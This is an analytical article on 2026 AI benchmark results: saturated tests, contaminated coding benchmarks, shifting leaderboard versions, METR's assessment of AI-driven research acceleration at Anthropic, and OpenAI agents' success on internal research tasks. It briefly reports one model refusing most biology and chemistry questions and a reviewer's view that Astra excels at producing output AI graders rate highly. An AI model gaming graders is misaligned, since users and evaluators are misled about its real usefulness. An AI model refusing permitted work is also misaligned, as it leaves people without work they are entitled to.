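OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize agreed that the result was a major advance, and found that with the adapter Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so doing well on them doesn't show how a model would handle less clearly defined problems.

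### FrontierMath Tier 4 and its faulty problems

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original maths problems, kept unpublished to prevent contamination, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

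The two percentages come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, which fixed or removed faulty problems and left 43 in Tier 4. The errors had affected 42% of problems across FrontierMath. A correct solution gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the maximum score on the old version was probably below 100%. The corrections account for little of the rise. Even if Tier 4 had seven more problems and Astra failed them all, it would have solved about 84% of the 50.

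The scores in OpenAI's table fit a test of 41 scored problems, each worth more than two percentage points. Astra solved 40, Fable 5.1 solved 36 and Opus 5 solved 30. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Fable 5.1's score changed after the launch. It was 87.8% in the first copy, 78% about three hours later and 83% the next day, which would be 36, 32 and 34 problems. OpenAI has since restored the 87.8%. Over about a day, Astra's published lead over its closest rival therefore varied between four and eight problems.

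Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and that this became public only when the company announced o3, which scored about 25% on the problems used at the time. The software company Vellum cites a notice from Epoch that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the problem set. That access could have helped Astra somewhat, but it can't explain why Fable 5.1, from a company without it, also came close to the maximum score.

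### How long a hard benchmark lasts

On ARC-AGI-2, the second set of ARC Prize's grid puzzles, most of the early progress also came in a few jumps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported that OpenAI's score rose from 17.6% with GPT-5.1 to 52.9% with GPT-5.2, which came out four weeks later.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between |
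|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 3%, April 2025 | 95.0%, September 2026 | 17 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5%, March 2026 | 70.3%, November 2026 | 8 months |

These lifetimes are short partly because people who build a benchmark choose problems that current models fail, often of similar difficulty. The table is therefore poor evidence that progress is accelerating, but it does show that a single benchmark is useful to a forecaster for only a short time. A score is informative when it is well away from both ends of the scale, say between 10% and 90%. On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, only three of the records above fall in that range. With the adapter, Astra's first published score was already at the top of the scale.

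A saturated benchmark can still be useful for tracking cost. The o3 preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 at about $27 per puzzle. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% in November 2026 at $0.17 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's figures in Zvi's review of the model. The price fell about 160-fold in 23 months, or 14-fold a year, while the score rose. This is faster than the five- to tenfold yearly decline that Epoch estimates in general, although the o3 price was an estimate.

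### What went wrong with SWE-bench

Until early 2026, developers usually compared models' coding ability on SWE-bench Verified. Each task is a real problem from an open-source project, and a model succeeds if its repair passes the project's tests. By December 2025 the leading models had similar scores. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) listed 80.9% for Opus 4.5, 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

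On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 82 of them (59.4% of those audited, and about 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. If no correct solution could pass the tests for those 82 problems, a model could score at most about 84% through skill alone, and the leading models had nearly reached that score.

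OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A faulty test may accept only the fix that the project's programmers made, so a model that remembers this fix can pass where a more skilful one fails. Above a certain point, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorisation. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and in September Epoch rated it "Flawed".

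OpenAI soon dropped SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in four programming languages, from its announcements too. GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on it in December 2025, but nine months later the company left both SWE-bench tests out of Astra's table. Any benchmark of public code can be contaminated in the same way.

Astra's cybersecurity results suggest how large the effect could be. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that models might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second version from 20 flaws that became known between June and August 2026, after Astra's April knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39% on that version. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so recall may not account for the whole difference. Still, a reader who saw only the 100% would greatly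 overestimate how well Astra exploits new flaws.

### Three rankings in one week

Artificial Analysis combines its tests into a weighted average, the Intelligence Index. Agent tasks and general knowledge work count for 30% each, and coding and scientific reasoning for 20% each. The firm changed the tests twice in the week after Astra's release. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* followed the result:

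| Index version | From | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | Astra's release | 61 | 66 |
| 4.2 | 4 September 2026 | 55 | 57 |
| 4.3 | 7 September 2026 | 53 | 53 |

Neither model had changed. Version 4.2 of the index dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the leading models all scored above 90%. Version 4.3 introduced a harder Terminal-Bench, which Astra led by 7.1 points. Because the test had a weight of 10%, that lead was worth 0.7 points on the index. Version 4.3 also replaced a test of banking support with a test of business workflows. Astra came first on the new test, whereas TNW reported that it had done worse than Sol on the old one.

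Artificial Analysis had already planned these changes for version 5 and brought them forward. The changes also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 45%, which makes the index harder to game. The reasons for the changes are good, but a five-point lead that disappeared in four days was not strong evidence about which model is better.

The revisions changed OpenAI's own measured progress even more. On version 4.1.1, Astra beat Sol by 0.3 points. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces Artificial Analysis's first assessment, which was that Astra performed about as well as Sol and cost more. On version 4.3, Astra led Sol by six points. Astra itself has not changed, but its score has risen from 53 in September to 57 on the current version, which could be mistaken for progress.

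### Effort, cost and partial credit

At maximum effort, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 points on version 4.3. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63, although both companies charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Most of the difference came from output length, which Artificial Analysis measured at 27,000 tokens per task for Astra and 78,000 for Fable. At low effort, Astra's cost fell to $0.82 per task. Token prices alone are therefore a poor basis for estimating the cost of a task.

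On GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks, Astra took 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45, but its rating was about 45 points lower.

OpenAI's table gives each model's best score at any effort setting, which probably explains one of the changes Forlini found. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published post used the 99.9% from high effort. Taking the best of six runs also tends to favor lucky ones, because scores vary a little by chance. The effect is tiny here, but it could amount to several points on a small test with scores near 50%.

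Other changes are harder to explain. Astra's rate on OpenAI's own hallucination test, which counts false or misleading claims, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that results on most tests vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, objected that the system card omits even the number of questions in this test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI found late changes unsurprising, but wants companies to say what changed whenever they revise a score.

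Partial credit can also change a ranking. Suppose every task has ten objectives and Model A always completes nine of them, while Model B completes all ten in half of its tasks and five in the rest. With partial credit, A scores 90% and B 75%. If only finished tasks count, A scores 0% and B 50%. Artificial Analysis publishes both measures for AutomationBench-AA, its test of business workflows. Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit but completed only 41.6% of the workflows. The second number will matter more to a business that has to check and finish the other 58% by hand.

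### GPT-6.2 Astra against Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI claimed on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the cost. Fable's score was for a higher effort setting and left out nine of the 122 tasks, and both choices affect the comparison.

Fable 5.2's nine missing tasks probably don't overturn GPT-6.2 Astra's lead. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 59.3% in September. If those scores are on the same scale, GPT-6.2 Astra has about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 about 59%. Fable would have 62% with full marks on all nine missing tasks and 54.6% with no marks, so Astra would lead by between 2.5 and 10 points. This is still only one benchmark, and the published gap on it equals fewer than seven complete tasks.

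The cost claim is weaker, because OpenAI chose a favorable case. In the same announcement's comparison on legal work, Astra cost about a sixth as much as Fable, rather than a twentieth. Zvi called the chart for Agents' Last Exam the most extreme of the set and assumed there was no good reason to run Fable at maximum. He also noted that in most of OpenAI's charts the best Claude scores are close to the best OpenAI scores, and that OpenAI's advantage is mainly in price.

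Independent results fit that reading. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points the week before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Fable 5.2 kept the lead afterwards, but only at maximum effort. At the xhigh effort setting, the leading models tie at 62, according to Zvi. The two models are also level on Epoch's index. OpenAI's claim to offer similar ability for less money is therefore well supported, much more so than its claim to a clear lead.

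User reviews were less favourable than the benchmark results. Every, a company of about 30 people that tests new models on its own work, said nobody on its team loved GPT-6.2 Astra and nobody who tried it switched back to it. Its staff found the writing worse than before and said the model stopped too soon on larger coding projects. People with hard problems in maths and science were much happier with it, and one finished a project with Astra after two months of work with Opus 5.5. Others liked it best as an assistant directed by a Claude model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

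These reports come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how most customers feel. Zvi's main complaint is that Astra often misjudges what the user meant, which benchmarks don't test because their tasks spell out exactly what is required. He also thinks the model is very good at producing output that AI graders rate highly. If so, its scores on AI-graded tests will overstate how useful people find it.

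### How to read a release table

The steps below use other rows from the September table as examples.

1. Check whether the test can still separate the models. On GPQA Diamond, Astra scored 96.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much cheaper kind of model, scored 95.3%. The test has 198 questions, so the gap is between one and two questions.

2. Read the footnotes for that row. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is nearly 12 points, but the Claude scores come from a modified version of the test. For ScreenSpot-Pro, the score under Fable 5's name belongs to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. If the test or the harness differs between two models, look for a run in which both are the same.

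3. Find out why cells are blank. Fable has no scores on three of the biology and chemistry tests because it refuses most of the questions. For a biologist who might buy access, that matters more than a few points either way. In other cases a rival's own announcement or an independent leaderboard may have the missing number.

4. Compare the gap with the size of the test. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, chance alone typically moves its score by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 66 tasks and a pass rate of 57%, that is about six points. Comparing two models on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, but a lead of two points still means very little.

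5. Look up the effort settings and the cost per task, and compare the models at a price you would actually pay. If the table gives only maximum scores, the order may be different at the setting you use.

6. Wait a week or two for independent runs, and write down the version of every benchmark or index beside the score. For a trend over several releases, use only scores from the same version and the same harness, even if that leaves fewer points on the chart.

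## METR's assessment of Anthropic: is progress itself getting faster?

Benchmark tables and public indices mostly cover released models. Researchers inside a company also know how its unreleased models score, how much computation went into them and how much of the work AI did. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, they concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

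If that is right, forecasts based on past trends may underestimate how fast models will improve, because better models would speed up the research that produces the next ones. METR's own main concern was that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly.

### What METR could see

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to METR's summary of the data, which Zvi reproduces, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation by area, measures of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and counts of code written. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few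 cases, Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive to share.

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

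Publishing everything might not have settled the matter either. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

### From 15 points a year to 29

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. After that date they rose about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate, which was therefore about 15. By this measure Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

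| Basis of the estimate | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The second row best shows how fragile the result is. A confidence interval usually covers only the noise that remains once the method is chosen, and here the choice of method matters at least as much. At the low end of that row, the pace would have risen only from 15 points a year to about 17. Such choices are hard to avoid when, as Lewis objected, the index's units may not be equal.

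Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress. If its true rate before October 2025 was 20 points a year rather than 15, the present rate would be only 1.45 times as high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own scores could be the better guide.

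Public measures don't show a doubling. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the record on Epoch's index rose about 16 points a year, close to the earlier trend of 14. If the pace of the whole frontier had doubled, the change should be visible on Epoch's index as well as on the AECI. Anthropic could still have sped up on its own if it was catching up with its rivals, or if it hadn't yet released its best models.

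Time horizons provide another rough check. If every five index points double the 80% horizon, gaining 15 points a year means a doubling every four months, and gaining 29 means one about every two months. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months for public models, which is much closer to Anthropic's old pace than its new one. But the five-point rule is rough, so this is only a weak reason to doubt the 1.9-fold speedup.

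METR notes that the AECI mainly covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that progress on messier work may be slower. It also notes that several of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that real-world effects had sometimes grown faster than the index.

### Unreleased models and the Mythos jump

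Part of this estimate comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released, so outsiders could not have made it. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones by the codenames METR received. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

Without the internal models, a single jump would also explain the scores well. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was using internally by March 2026, scored far above earlier models. If progress then continued at its old speed, a straight line fitted through the whole period would still be steeper than the old trend. Zvi was always sceptical of this explanation but considers it a defensible reading of the public models. He thinks the internal models rule it out, because their scores kept rising faster than the old rate after the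 jump.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined the jump before METR's assessment. It suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more computation than Anthropic's usual trend would predict, since leaked information described a new tier of models larger than Opus. The jump could then be temporary, and progress could slow again once computation returned to trend. Anthropic might also have tuned the model to its internal benchmarks, which would raise its score there more than in Epoch's independent tests.

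After METR published its chart, a LessWrong user refitted it in several ways, with Opus 5.5 doing the plotting. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump plus a smaller increase in speed fits quite well:

| Reading of the chart | Later slope relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's change of slope in October 2025, with no jump | 1.9 |
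| A jump at Mythos, with a new slope from then on | 1.63 |
| A jump at Mythos, with a new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The ten-week delay allows for the time researchers need to learn to use a better model and then train the next one with its help. dprkay concludes that the pace may well be double the old rate now but was closer to 1.5 times that rate for much of 2026. The chart has few models and large error bars, so dprkay also accepts that the whole pattern could be noise.

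The gap between Anthropic's internal and public models is small. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points above them, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. The internal evidence against a jump being the whole explanation therefore probably depends mostly on the finished Model 3 and on Model 4, which dprkay takes to be a Mythos model. The next two models could change that conclusion.

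A fit to the Opus models alone gives an even steeper slope of about 35 points a year. That can't continue for long while the Mythos line rises by only 27 to 29, because the weaker tier would overtake the stronger one. dprkay attributes the steeper slope to distillation, which means Anthropic can now train Opus models on the output of Mythos. If that's right, some of the recent rise in the Opus line comes from catching up to Mythos.

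### Anthropic's estimates and its threshold of two

The difference between 1.5 and 2 matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which treats a sustained, AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga (2026). The company was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests of research tasks were starting to saturate.

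A private version of the report was less clear-cut. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

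METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

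Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up rose in the autumn, from 1.5 or more in September's system card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed its own higher figure of 1.9 to including newer models still awaiting release. Much of the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 therefore comes from which models were included in the fit, and the wide interval covers both numbers.

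The company's threshold also measures something different from METR's headline figure of 1.9. The threshold concerns progress caused by AI, and the August risk report compared research with AI to research without it. METR's figure compares two periods and includes every cause of the change.

### What it means for AI to cause 80% of the speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes contributed heavily when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

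Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9. The increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without the additional help from AI the pace would be 1.18, so AI has multiplied it by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The same calculation for other values gives:

| New pace relative to the old | AI's multiplier if it caused 50% of the increase | AI's multiplier if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
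| 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

On METR's central figures, the additional help from AI since October 2025 falls short of a doubling. But Anthropic's researchers already used AI before then, so a comparison with no AI at all has to include that earlier help. If AI had already made research 1.25 times as fast, the total speedup would be about 2. In METR's (2026) survey on AI use, respondents looking back to March 2025 thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. That figure is self-reported and covers individual work, so it can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it shows that the case is close.

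METR has seen Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, though it is less sure what does. Steady exponential growth in computation tends to produce a straight line on the index. If computation were the only driver and had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow sixteenfold a year to double the slope.

This finding can be consistent with the Mythos jump, because the long-run trend in computation could be steady even if Mythos Preview received an unusually large amount and some of the Opus models around it received less. dprkay suggests that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may have been well below the trend. Anthropic's figures for each model would show whether this is true, but METR couldn't publish them.

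### Staff polls, lines of code and Claude's share of the work

Anthropic staff report much larger effects than a doubling. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and a speedup in one person's work doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job becomes only 1.85 times as fast. The company may gain even less, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to finish. A poll answer of 12 is therefore consistent with a doubling of progress, but the polls do little to confirm it.

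In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for drawing conclusions from a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for such claims. A fourfold gain should mean that AI systems are as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, at everything from coding to meetings. The post describes an effect that large as very unlikely.

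Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that the figure implies that researchers' output more than doubled. He tried several standard economic models, and all gave that result as long as the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

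A simple model of this kind multiplies output by the growth in code raised to the power of coding's share of the job. If coding is half of the job, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the output. If coding is a third of the job, output doubles. If a line of new code is worth only half as much as an old one, the effective growth in code is fourfold, and the output multipliers fall to 2 and 1.6. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on code quality. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

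In September Anthropic introduced another measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share went from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index isn't independent of the systems it describes. Six months of data also allow very different extrapolations. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches it as early as October 2026.

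The interviews suggest that AI is still far from running the research, even when it leads tasks under supervision. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life" that this might soon change.

### Hiring, spending and other inputs

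METR's staff hadn't expected to find a clear acceleration. Research tends to become harder as the easier discoveries run out, so a company usually needs more and more researchers and computation to keep the same pace. To double the pace, it would probably have to increase at least one input a great deal. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected the pace to rise this year to only 1.15 to 1.3 times its earlier level.

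AI labour has grown very quickly, but Anthropic has expanded other inputs too. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mention hiring, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. A third prefers a non-AI explanation that Anthropic removed from the text. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. Steady growth at that rate would have contributed to the old trend as well as the new one, so hiring can explain the change only if it sped up or brought in unusually good people.

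The effect of AI also depends partly on spending, because a company can get more out of the same model by running more copies of it for longer. dprkay reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that the top tenth of its researchers by usage each used at least $7,500 of tokens a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost were a tenth of that, it would be about $190,000 per researcher over 250 working days, and three more doublings would raise it to $1.5 million.

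The forecast depends heavily on whether the gains come from better models or from more spending on them. Better models can each speed up work on the next generation, but if the gains come mostly from spending, the pace should level off when budgets do, and using fewer tokens per task would only delay the slowdown. METR's guess of 80% combines the two sources, because a researcher who uses ten times as many tokens on the same model counts as being helped by AI.

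METR found no evidence that shortages of algorithms, computation or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the details of this analysis, and that may be the most important omission for readers, because several forecasters shortened their timelines after the assessment, and how far they should shorten them depends on whether the faster pace can last.

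### METR's independence and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic invited METR, chose what to show it and made the final decision on what to publish. METR took no payment for the assessment and used most of Anthropic's free tokens to analyse the data, according to Bot Mutiny.

METR disclosed other reasons for caution. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computation between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

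It is unclear whether these arrangements would push the estimate up or down. A high figure suggests danger, which is awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had called in September for a slower pace. It also suggests a technical lead, which is welcome as the company prepares to sell shares to the public. METR did say that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and METR's own estimate is far below what the staff polls would suggest. The control over publication is a more serious weakness than the tokens or the job offer because it prevents anyone else from finding a mistake.

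Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the research, though it is hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

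His argument is reasonable for a specific training method but weaker for aggregate figures, such as the growth in headcount or the share of the acceleration at each stage of training. Those figures would help outsiders judge the attribution without revealing how to copy anything. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace, including where the company stands against its safety policy. Zvi would go further and have Congress request the unredacted report, by subpoena if necessary.

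### Evidence that would separate the explanations

New AECI scores should show fairly soon whether Mythos brought only a single jump. Anthropic's best model should gain about 7 points in six months if the old pace of 15 points a year has returned, or about 14 if the pace is 29. Two or three models would be enough to see that difference. Telling METR's slope of 1.9 from dprkay's 1.63 would take much longer, because they differ by only about two points over six months. Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next frontier model to January, which will delay some of this evidence.

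Researchers could separate AI's contribution from that of other inputs by using the dates when Anthropic's teams first got each new model. If AI is the cause, progress should speed up after those dates, with the largest speed-up in areas where AI does most of the work. dprkay expects the effect to appear three to six months later in pretraining than in later training. A speed-up that began before the new models arrived, or that followed hiring or extra spending on experiments, would suggest other causes. METR may have seen such data, but the public report gives no figures for separate stages of training.

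An experiment would measure the gain from newer models more directly than staff polls do. Anthropic could pick some teams at random, give them only last year's models for a few weeks and compare their results with those of the other teams. This would slow Anthropic's progress somewhat, and teams used to the newer models might do worse than they would have done a year ago. Repeating the experiment with the newest model and a smaller token budget would show how much of the gain depends on spending.

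METR could also run the same assessment at OpenAI and Google. If their unreleased models show no acceleration on a common set of benchmarks, Anthropic's figure probably reflects its slow start, its own inputs or its choice of tests. If all three companies sped up in the months after their researchers got much better models, despite hiring and spending at different rates, the acceleration would be much harder to explain without AI.

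## AI agents on real work at OpenAI, Google and Epoch

OpenAI has published monthly figures on how often AI agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. Google has released a similar chart for a single period, and Epoch AI has tried models on its staff's work. In each case the models did much worse than a forecaster would expect from their benchmark results. People disagree about whether the gap is growing, and about how much of it comes from the models rather than from how the companies measured it.

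### How OpenAI judges its agents

OpenAI released its first figures on 6 September 2026 and an update on 18 November. It used requests that researchers made to coding agents in the course of their work, rather than a fixed list of tasks. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to look for evidence of how each task turned out. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It also dropped any point on the chart that had fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

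METR timed people on most of its tasks, whereas OpenAI relies on estimates of how long tasks take people. If those estimates are double the true times, any time horizon calculated from them is also twice as long as it should be. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably biases the sample too. Clear-cut tasks may be overrepresented, because it is much easier to tell whether a training run started than whether an analysis was sound.

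The September figures also counted a task as a success if a researcher had stepped in to help. In the six months before that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. The November figures are for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

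In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later it reported that its agents failed nearly two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks when working without human help. The statements are consistent because the definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate, but someone who read only the first would expect a much more reliable system.

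Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of its research that Claude leads weights tasks by human working time and counts those in which Claude does most of the job from a broad prompt under supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). OpenAI's figure measures something different, so a company could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

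### Good at watching training runs, poor at serving code

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's November report with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks.

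| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Some of the lowest scores are for coding, even though AI developers train and test that skill most. A likely reason is that the code in these tasks has to fit into a large private system and keep working, while most coding benchmarks supply a self-contained problem and a test.

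Because the rates differ so much, the average also depends on what people delegate. If half of the requests are for monitoring and half for serving code, agents succeed 52% of the time. With the same model, the average rises to 68% if monitoring makes up 80% of requests and drops to 36% if it makes up 20%. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement since March.

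The bias could raise or lower the success rate. Researchers may have learned which jobs the agents do well, which would raise it. They may also have delegated harder jobs as the models improved, which would lower it, and OpenAI did see them delegate more high-level and longer work over the year. Researchers presumably avoid delegating many tasks that they expect an agent to fail, so agents would probably succeed less often across all of OpenAI's research than they do on delegated tasks.

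High-level planning accounted for very little of the agents' output in September. When researchers named the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex. One told OpenAI that their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are recollections from a handful of interviews, but they describe a contribution that a success rate on delegated tasks would not measure.

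### Why researchers pay for agents that often fail

OpenAI's researchers use these agents heavily despite the failures. The company values their use at the prices it charges customers:

| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

At October's rate, the median researcher would use about $600,000 worth of tokens in 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, and researchers don't pay the bill themselves, so the spending is weak evidence of what the work is worth.

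OpenAI also asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers in another poll would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. The choices were hypothetical and the respondents work for the company that sells the agents, though it would take a very large bias to produce 27 out of 28.

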